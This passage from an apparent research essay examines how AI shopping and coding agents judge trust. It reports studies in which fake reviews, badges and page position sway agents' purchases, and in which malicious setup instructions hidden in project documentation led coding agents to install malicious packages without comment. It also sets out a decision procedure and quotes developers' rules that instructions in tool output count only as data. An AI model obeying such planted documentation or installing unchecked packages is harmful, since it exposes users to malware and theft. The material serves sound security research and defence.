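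Bansal and colleagues found a much larger problem, which is that models chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. An assistant that accepts the first adequate offer never compares track records, so a business would gain more from replying quickly than from having a good record, whether real or fake.

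### What a rating is worth to a shopping agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how strongly agents respond to ratings and endorsements. They showed each agent a mock shop page with eight products and asked it to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. This randomization let them measure how each feature affected the agents' choices.

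The researchers summarised the choices with a standard statistical model in which each feature adds an amount β to a product's appeal. If an agent chooses a product with probability p, adding the feature changes that probability to

p′ = p × e^β / (p × e^β + 1 − p)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge has a β of 1.06, which multiplies the odds of choosing a product by e^1.06, or about 2.9. If Claude would choose a product 10% of the time without the badge, it would choose it about 24% of the time with the badge (0.29/(0.29 + 0.9)).

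The table applies this to a product with a 10% chance of being chosen. The last two rows are calculations from the published estimates. In the final row, a seller adds 25 fake five-star reviews to a product with 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, which raises the average to 4.6.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
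| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| 25 fake five-star reviews | 16.6% | 23.1% | 17.6% |

A couple of dozen fake reviews could more than double this product's sales to buyers who use GPT-4.1. The agents paid some attention to who was behind a claim: they rewarded the shop's own endorsement and slightly penalised advertising. But the page showed only an average rating and a number of reviews, and no reader, human or AI, could have told from these whether the reviews were real. Trusting those figures is reasonable only if the shop removes most fake reviews.

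Other results are plainly errors of judgement. Moving a product from the bottom right corner of the page to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, even though position was unrelated to quality. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to help. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a different product 28.7% of the time.

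Allouah and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite a product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. The gains came mostly from a quarter of the cases, and in the rest the new description made no clear difference.

Both studies date from October 2025 and tested models well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models may handle ratings and fake awards better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Microsoft's market. But a newer version can behave differently without being better. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to the top row.

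### Evidence that assistants leave unopened

In Shan's trials from August and September 2026, coding assistants almost never opened a project's signatures or other provenance files before deciding whether to install it.

Assistants didn't check more often when more evidence was available. They opened some of it before starting the installation in 4 of 192 trials with a build attestation, but in none of the 192 trials with all four kinds of evidence. Requiring approval for commands didn't increase checking either. In half of the main trials, Shan used a program that had to grant permission before each command. Assistants looked at the evidence first in 3 of those 960 trials and in 6 of the other 960. A script granted every request, so the trials don't show how a cautious human reviewer would have affected the results. In four further trials, Claude Sonnet 5 opened the evidence only after starting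 the installation.

Some copies of the projects contained contradictory information about themselves, such as an ambiguous author identity. Assistants declined to install 19% of these and 14% of the unaltered copies, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested whether assistants notice an attack in a project's setup instructions. The altered instructions pointed the assistant to a misspelled package name, an untrusted registry or a version with known security holes. The experiment covered twelve scenarios and seven models, which ran in four harnesses, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and decide what the model may do.

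Models that installed a malicious package without comment could identify the attack when asked about it. The harness mattered as much as the model. The same model could catch a malicious package in one harness and install that package in another.

This suggests that the models often had the information to spot the danger but didn't use it while trying to finish the task. But asking a model about the danger also gives it a hint, so the results should be compared with how often the same model flags harmless packages.

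Bagmar and Saraf also cite earlier work in which coding agents with strong defences never obeyed an openly malicious instruction. When the researchers hid the same content in documentation that the agents reused, the attack succeeded between 11.6% and 33.5% of the time. FakeGit's READMEs also rely on agents following documentation instead of treating it as a stranger's claim.

According to Shan, no combination of model and harness detected the versions with known security holes. That failure may have a different cause, because a model's training data can't include vulnerabilities discovered after its training, though a program can look them up. *YUL* (2026), which proposes its own checks for coding agents, reports that Bagmar and Saraf's automatic check before installation catches 10 of their 11 attack scenarios.

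Models seem fairly good at reasoning about trust when given the facts. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), the best combinations of model and prompt answered nearly all questions about the basic properties of trust correctly. They had more trouble with passing trust along a chain and combining it from several sources. In the maximum-flow example, Ana has to do both to decide how far to trust Dev through Ben and Chloe. Researchers have no single accepted rule for either, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements. The tests also supply the links between people, so they don't measure whether a model can tell if those links are genuine.

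### Missing evidence, not looking, or poor judgement

For software, the evidence suggests that agents fail mostly because they don't inspect the files. Shan gave agents the files but they didn't open them, and Claude recognised the FakeGit repository as suspicious in the runs where it inspected the contents. For shopping, the more basic problem is missing information, since an average rating doesn't show who wrote the reviews. Poor judgement is clearest in the older shopping agents, which favoured products based partly on their position. It's unclear how often current models would misjudge a track record they had examined.

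One experiment could separate the three causes. Researchers would build a closed copy of GitHub containing pairs of projects that look equally established, one with an earned history and the other with a fabricated one. Agents would choose projects for ordinary programming tasks under four conditions, each adding something to the one before.

| What the agent gets | What an improvement on the previous row would mean |
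|---|---|
| The task and its usual tools | (starting point) |
| An instruction to check each project's history first | The agent could have found the evidence but wasn't looking |
| The results of the checks, such as who gave the stars and who merged the changes | The agent couldn't find the evidence or carry out the checks |
| How often real and fabricated projects show each result | The agent had the facts but didn't know what they were worth |

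The agent would probably still make some mistakes even in the last condition. To find out why, the researchers could apply a simple statistical formula to the same facts. If the formula separated the real projects from the fabricated ones and the agent didn't, the agent would be misjudging the evidence. If the formula failed too, the evidence would be insufficient to tell them apart.

The score has to include the genuine projects an agent rejects, because an agent could avoid all malware by rejecting everything. An agent that accepts 90% of genuine projects and 30% of fabricated ones has a likelihood ratio of 3, so its approval would be weak evidence that a project is genuine. The experiment would also have to be far larger than Island's tests. To be 95% confident that an agent accepts fewer than 1% of fabricated projects, researchers would need about 300 trials without a failure. They would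 have to repeat the trials for every new model and harness, since a change in either can reverse the result.

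## How an agent should weigh the signals

After checking a package's stars, history and signatures, an agent still has to decide whether to install it. It can use probability theory to turn the evidence into a decision, but it has to supply the numbers, and several of them will be guesses.

### A decision procedure

Suppose a package is worth B dollars to the user if it is safe and costs her L dollars if it is malicious. If p is the probability that it is malicious, installing it makes sense when

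(1 − p) × B > p × L

In other words, the odds that the package is safe must be better than L/B to 1. An agent can apply this rule in five steps:

1. Estimate what the user would gain from a safe package and lose from a malicious one. This gives the odds that the evidence has to reach.
2. Ask what each signal attests. A signature may show where a package came from, but not whether its author is honest.
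3. Ask what each signal would cost this particular adversary to fake, and estimate its likelihood ratio (how much more often safe packages show it than malicious ones).
4. Look for signals that could all come from one source, and count them once.
5. Multiply the prior odds by the remaining ratios and compare the result with L/B. If the odds are good enough, install the package. If they aren't, limit the damage it can do, wait for more evidence, ask a human or do without it.

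The formula and the multiplication are standard decision theory, but the numbers are a matter of judgement. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios of most signals, and they depend on the adversary. A thousand GitHub stars cost about $100 in 2024, which would deter a prankster but not a thief who hopes to rob hundreds of users. The prior odds depend on how the agent came across the package. A library the user asked for by name is less likely to be malicious than one that turned up in a search for an obscure tool, since attackers can plant projects to appear in such searches.

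The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $50,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $500. That is reasonable for a large company, but an agent acting for someone with $50,000 in savings should insist on better odds.

### A package worth $20

Suppose an agent finds a package that would save its user $20 worth of work. Before looking at any evidence, the agent puts the chance of malice at 1%. A malicious package could cost the user $50,000, so the odds that the package is safe have to be better than 2,500 to 1. They start at 99 to 1, so the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 25.

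The agent finds four reassuring signals, with these hypothetical ratios:

- The project has plenty of stars (1.5), but anyone can buy them.
- It has a long commit history (1.2), which an attacker can backdate or copy.
- A registry of agent tools lists it (1.0), but the registry copies its entries from GitHub.
- It has valid provenance (1.1) from a source that the agent has never heard of.

These multiply to 1.98. The table shows what the agent should do with this evidence and how three changes would affect the decision.

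| | Odds that the package is safe | Expected loss | Install? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the signals | 99 to 1 | $500 | No |
| With the four signals | 196 to 1 | $254 | No |
| With the four signals and a reference from a trusted party (ratio 20) | 3,920 to 1 | $13 | Yes |
| With the four signals and isolation that caps the loss at $500 | 196 to 1 | $2.50 | Yes |
| With a ratio of 5 wrongly assumed for each signal | 61,875 to 1 | $0.81 | Yes, by mistake |

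The four signals halve the chance of malice to about 0.5%, but the expected loss is still more than twelve times the benefit.

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Each of these signals might have deserved a ratio of 5 when it was harder to fake, and an agent that still used the old ratios would put its expected loss at 81 cents per package when it was really $254. If it installed 1,000 such packages, about five would be malicious, and its users would lose about $254,000 to save $20,000 worth of work.

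The reference changes the decision only if its ratio is at least about 13. With a ratio of 10, the expected loss would be about $25, and the agent should still refuse. A ratio of 20 is plausible if the trusted party has used the package for months or read its code. If that party has only looked at the same GitHub page, its opinion adds almost no evidence.

Isolation is a safer choice because it depends less on guesswork. With the loss capped at $500, installing is right if the odds that the package is safe are better than 25 to 1, which means a chance of malice below about 3.8%. The odds were 99 to 1 before the agent did any research, so it could skip the research and still be right to install. However, this works only if the package doesn't need access to anything valuable.

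Asking the user may help less than it seems. Suppose she would approve 95% of safe packages and 10% of malicious ones. Her approval then has a ratio of 9.5, which brings the expected loss down to about $27, still more than the package is worth. Asking helps more if she knows something the agent doesn't, for example that a colleague wrote the package or that the computer holds nothing worth stealing. She may also choose to take the risk, since it is her money. But an agent that asks about every package will probably teach her to click "yes" without reading.

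### Signals that share a source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that an attacker who has faked one is no more likely to have faked the next. Otherwise, the calculation for two signals is

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among packages that already show A

Suppose each of four signals appears on half of safe packages and a tenth of malicious ones. Each signal is then 5 times as common among safe packages, and if the signals were independent, the full set would be 625 times as common. But suppose a dealer sells all four as a bundle and the same tenth of attackers always buys it, so 10% of malicious packages show the full set. If safe packages also tend to have all four or none, the full set is only 5 times as common among them. If safe packages acquire each signal independently, only 6% of them have all four, and the ratio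 falls to about 0.6, which makes the full set slight evidence that a package is malicious.

With a combined ratio of 5, the expected loss in the $20 example is about $101. An agent that multiplied the ratios would therefore have been wrong to install the package even if each ratio really had been 5.

Agents will seldom have the figures for this calculation. An agent can instead look for signals that an attacker could get through a single act, and count only the strongest of them. The attackers that Orchid discovered copied a real project's commits, which gave them its history, dates and list of contributors. In the $20 example, one operator could have supplied all four signals, so the agent would count only the stars, which raises the expected loss from $254 to about $334.

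An attacker who steals a maintainer's account also gets its age, its reputation and often the right to publish. Santos-Grueiro could identify the publishing account, partly by inference, for 21 of the malicious npm releases in the attacks he reconstructed. All 21 came from accounts that had published the package before, so a check for an unfamiliar publisher would have caught none of them. In the axios attack, the account's email address had changed, but the attacker could have left it alone.

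### Waiting before using a new release

Waiting before installing a new release can give an agent more evidence, because somebody else may find malware in it. Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating a project's dependencies, now waits at least three days by default before proposing a new release, unless the release fixes a security problem. GitHub announced this default in July 2026 (Willison, *dependency-cooldowns*, 2026). pnpm waits one day by default. If no older release fits, it installs a newer one anyway, unless the user has set the waiting period explicitly.

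The idea is older than the current wave of attacks. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces it to Renovate, another update program, which added a delay in 2019 because npm lets developers withdraw a release within 72 hours. Projects that had already adopted a withdrawn release could stop working.

Even a short wait before installing new releases would have helped a great deal against hijacked packages. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. A seven-day wait would have kept out 40, and the removal time of the last one is unknown. Three days would have worked as well as seven, because none of those 40 is known to have lasted more than two and a half days. pnpm's rule against weaker publication evidence flags the five that a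 one-day wait would have missed, so using both would have stopped all 41.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a similar pattern in a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages that together have more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were online for roughly two hours. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports that William Woodruff looked at ten attacks from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that a seven-day wait would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%.

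These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed and documented, so they probably make waiting look better than it is. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system. The backdoor in XZ Utils, for example, went unnoticed for five weeks.

An agent can treat survival as another signal. If every honest release survives the wait, surviving one day has a likelihood ratio of 41/5, or about 8, and surviving three days has a ratio of about 41. For the $20 package, these ratios would cut the expected loss to about $31 after one day and $6 after three, so the agent could install it then. But the ratios come from new versions of established packages, which security companies watch closely. If nobody has examined the $20 package, its survival is very weak evidence that it is honest.

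Waiting is also risky when a release fixes a security hole. The Dependabot study cites Joël Cox and colleagues (2015), who found that outdated dependencies are associated with security risk. A reader of Brockmeier's article supposed that attackers could probe only 1% of vulnerable sites a day. A site that waited three days would then have about a 3% chance of being attacked. If one release in 10,000 is malicious, the site should install the fix at once. But an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so an agent should confirm the security hole with a source that the package's publisher doesn't control.

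### Does someone have to go first?

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting to install new releases works only because other people don't wait. Those people become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", and the users who wait are safe because someone else got hacked. He accepts that waiting makes sense for an individual but thinks it is a bad rule for everybody.

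Paterson would prefer an upload queue, where the registry holds each release for a few days before anyone can install it normally. Meanwhile, automatic scanners could examine the release and volunteers could try it. The registry would also notify the maintainers, who might discover that someone had published it without their knowledge. A stolen password would be less useful to an attacker, since the maintainers would have days to react. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" edition.

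Woodruff replied that people who wait are relying mostly on security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly. He also doubted that everyone would ever wait. The first point is a good answer for malware that scanners can recognise in the published file, but it fails when people discover malware only after it has harmed someone, because somebody then has to use it first. Woodruff agreed that upload queues would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

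A queue would suit AI agents particularly well because they often install packages separately with a single command, and a waiting period set in one project's configuration does not apply to those installations. Until registries adopt queues, the program that runs the agent should enforce the wait on every installation. Paterson makes a similar argument about Skills, the packaged instructions that agents download. He runs a site where agents share them, and he wants both a moderator and the agent's owner to review each upload because he thinks it would be "madness" to rely on telling the models to be careful.

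### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

An agent has to treat a package's description as evidence to weigh rather than an order to follow. Otherwise, an attacker doesn't need a good reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI both address this in the documents that describe how their models should behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines Claude's principals as those whose instructions it should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude (operators), and users. Web pages, search results, files and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take them into account but not simply obey them. By default, it should also be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, which makes sense because anyone can write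 one.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In the first version, from 2024, the platform's rules came first, followed by instructions from developers, users and tools. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* quotes the Spec's default rule that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and that instructions inside them are only information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still gives each instruction an authority level and says models should carefully control side effects when they fill in missing details.

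OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

The two companies therefore take much the same approach to instructions from strangers. But an agent that refuses to follow a web page's instructions still has to decide whether to believe the page's claims. It could ignore a malicious project's installation instructions and still accept the project's claim to have 263 useful tools.

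Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This is a sensible starting point, but the FakeGit attackers worked hard to make their projects look well established, so an agent also needs to ask how hard that appearance was to create. Anthropic also wants Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt when their instructions could do more harm. The formula applies the same principle to packages, since a larger L requires better odds.

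Anthropic's rules also say that when Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat their reports as information, not instructions. As evidence, those reports may amount to a single source. If three copies run the same search, read the same page and recommend the same package, the agent has learned little more than it would have from one copy.

### Other ways to classify trust between agents

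No standard taxonomy of trust between agents seems to exist yet, but several proposals sort agents or their relationships in ways that differ from this procedure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers by how much governance the agents share:

- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent.
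- Federated governance: several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
- Open environments: agents deal with each other over public infrastructure, with no central authority.

The tier determines which safeguards are available and who can use them. This helps estimate L because a company that controls every agent can shut one down quickly, while the victim of a stranger's agent may have no remedy. But shared governance is weak evidence about a particular package. An agent inside the company can pass on malware without anyone there intending harm, so the procedure would still include finding out what that agent had checked.

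Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose an open network in which agents check each other's identity and reputation before they cooperate. Each agent has separate reputations for different subjects, because a single score would let it earn trust in one field and abuse it in another. Separate reputations fit the question of what a signal attests, but the proposal differs from the decision procedure on when to check. The procedure starts with the possible loss, so it would let an agent skip these checks for a harmless job in a sandbox. The evidence for the reputation scheme so far comes from simulations.

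AgentValve, designed by Zhang and colleagues, caps the money at risk instead of estimating the probability that a provider is honest, which is useful when nobody knows the likelihood ratios. However, the cap applies only to the payment, so an agent could pay one cent for a malicious package, stay within its limit and still cost its user $50,000.
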